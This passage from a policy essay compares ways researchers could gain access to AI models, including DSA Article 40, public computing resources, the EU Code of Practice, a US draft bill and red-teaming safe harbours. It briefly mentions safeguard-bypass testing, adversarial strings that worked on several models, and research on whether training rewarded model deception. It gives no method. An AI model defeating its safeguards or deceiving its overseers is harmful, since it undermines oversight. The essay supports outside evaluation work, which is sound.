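OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would probably decide on requests about ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to be able to investigate how ChatGPT chooses and ranks the sources it cites. It is less clear whether the law covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web, but they argue that it might, because companies must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the designated service.

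A bigger limit is that Article 40 grants access to data, while most research on AI models requires experiments. The DSA never defines "data", and according to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms interpret the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous numbers. The delegated act is broader, and its examples include the results of tests on new features, records of moderation decisions and logs of changes to automated systems. By analogy, a researcher could plausibly request OpenAI's internal test results or the dates when it changed a filter.

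Researchers would find it much harder to use Article 40 to obtain activations for 2,000 new prompts, or answers from a version without refusal training. Those data don't exist until someone runs the experiment, so a company may object that it doesn't have them. Of the three research questions discussed earlier, Article 40 might help with whether training rewarded deception, because the answer depends partly on existing records, but it would do little for a team that needs to train probes. A law designed for AI would have to include a right to run approved experiments on a preserved version of the model.

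### Other possible gatekeepers

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several other ways to limit an AI company's control over access. The table compares who would control access under each proposal.

| Option | Who can refuse access | Who can appeal | Who could capture the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator orders access (Article 40) | The coordinator in the platform's EU base | The platform, by objection, mediation or lawsuit; the researcher, mainly by lawsuit | Platforms, if the host country depends on their taxes and jobs |
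| An independent intermediary chooses researchers | The intermediary, and the company unless a law or contract binds it | Whoever the intermediary's rules allow | Its funders, or companies that can threaten to leave |
| A public agency allocates computing (National AI Research Resource) | The agency | Applicants, who can usually only reapply | Politicians who set its budget, and companies that donate resources |
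| Companies must admit outside evaluators (EU Code of Practice) | The company, using criteria it publishes | A rejected evaluator can complain to the Commission but has no right to a place | The company, by choosing friendly evaluators |
| Companies promise access (White House accord) | The company | Nobody has a legal claim to access | The company |
| Government evaluators work inside companies (SAFE AI Act draft) | The government, which would choose the evaluators | Companies, probably in court; outside researchers would gain no right of their own | The administration in power, or companies that hire its officials |
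| Researchers need no invitation (legal safe harbour) | Nobody, for tests on public models | Researchers whose accounts the company closes, if it agrees to a review | Whoever decides what counts as good faith |

### An independent intermediary

Harrington and Vermeulen's 2024 report for Mozilla proposed an independent intermediary between AI companies and researchers. It could vet researchers and judge proposals for several companies, so a researcher would need only one background check. It could also hire specialists who understand activations and fine-tuning, which would be hard for 27 national regulators.

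Social Science One failed because it could not make Facebook deliver the data, and an outside intermediary would have the same weakness. An AI company would have to sign a contract that made the intermediary's decisions binding, apart from a short list of security exceptions, and pay several years' costs in advance. The company could still decline to renew, so the intermediary's staff might avoid approving projects that could drive away a large member.

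An intermediary that advised a regulator would be stronger, because the regulator could turn the intermediary's recommendations into orders. The delegated act goes a little way toward this by letting coordinators consult experts with no ties to the platform or the applicants. Rejected researchers would also need someone to appeal to, such as a panel whose members did not take part in the original decision.

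### A public agency that allocates computing

The US National AI Research Resource is a public programme for sharing computing power, data and AI tools. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot a year later with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Researchers based in the US submit proposals, and the agencies and their partners allocate time on supercomputers and commercial cloud services.

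A company can't stop a critic from running an open-weight model on a public supercomputer, but this independence extends only to models the company has chosen to publish. For closed models, the pilot relied on gifts, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how much to give and for what. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate change.

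The resource therefore gives researchers more computing power but not permission for deeper access to companies' models. Its reviewers could still act as gatekeepers for that access, since they already judge research proposals and have nothing to sell. Congress would have to require companies to accept the reviewers' decisions, or federal agencies could make acceptance a condition of buying a company's models.

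### Duties under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks, signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate it. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early on and failed to appoint any. After release, they must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its raw reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

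This goes well beyond an ordinary API account and covers experiments that Article 40 barely addresses. But the company still selects the evaluators, and the word "suitable" gives it wide discretion. A company could publish reasonable criteria, accept three organisations it already works with and reject 30 others. The code also concerns severe risks, so it doesn't help a team studying how a model represents grammar.

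The Commission's own powers are stronger. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse. In such an evaluation, the company doesn't choose who examines its model. But the experts work for the Commission, and academics can't use this power to pursue their own questions.

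### The White House accord and the SAFE AI Act

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic made a voluntary promise to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI chose the four organisations for its embedded assessments, and METR would have had no legal claim to a place if OpenAI had left it out. Voluntary promises can still produce results quickly. OpenAI signed contracts with all four within months, while Article 40 took more than three years to go from law to a working application form. An accord seems useful for trying out forms of access before a legislature makes them compulsory.

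The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would require AI companies to host government evaluators, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Permanent evaluators with legal backing could follow a training run from beginning to end, and the company could not remove them for an unwelcome report. These evaluators would be much more like bank supervisors than METR's team at Anthropic is.

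But this would move the gatekeeper into government, where other people have reasons to influence it. The draft would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose officials have already been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted fast progress could appoint lenient evaluators, and one in dispute with a particular company could send hostile ones. Fixed terms of office and a duty to publish findings would help. Academics would also need a separate right of access to check the government's conclusions.

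### Research without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a public model, so some research doesn't require anyone to choose between gatekeepers. But companies' terms of service often forbid the tests. For example, a researcher might show that a chatbot's safeguards fail by getting it to explain how to make a weapon, which is what the terms are meant to prevent. The company can then close the account or threaten to sue, much as Facebook shut out the Ad Observatory.

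*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for the same work. The first promise is worth much less without the second, because a researcher whose account is suspended can't finish the study.

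A company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because criminals would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or the National AI Research Resource could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could give people a fair way to appeal suspensions. Vouching would bring back a gatekeeper, but it would be outside the company and would judge only whether someone is trustworthy, not their research question. People whom no institution will vouch for could still try to regain access through an appeal.

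In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for security research, such as finding ways that users' data could be stolen, but these did not clearly cover tests for bias or dangerous advice. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little security to anyone whose findings might embarrass them.

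The EU code has since gone further. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. The company can ask them to delay publication, normally by no more than 30 working days. The promise covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, and it seems to protect evaluators the company has accepted more clearly than people who test its models through ordinary accounts.

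Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports of more than just security flaws, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer affected. The shared centre matters because the same flaw often affects models from several developers. For example, the same gibberish strings worked on both GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a report to only one company would have left the other's users exposed.

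Such a centre would have some of a gatekeeper's power, because it could bury a report or send it to the wrong people. Researchers could limit that power by keeping the right to publish after a fixed period, as security researchers commonly do.

A company gives up little by offering a safe harbour, which could protect thousands of people at once. It also suits journalists and independent researchers, whom the DSA's vetting excludes. But it doesn't give researchers access to any new part of the model, so those who need activations, a helpful-only version or training records would still have to go through one of the other gatekeepers.
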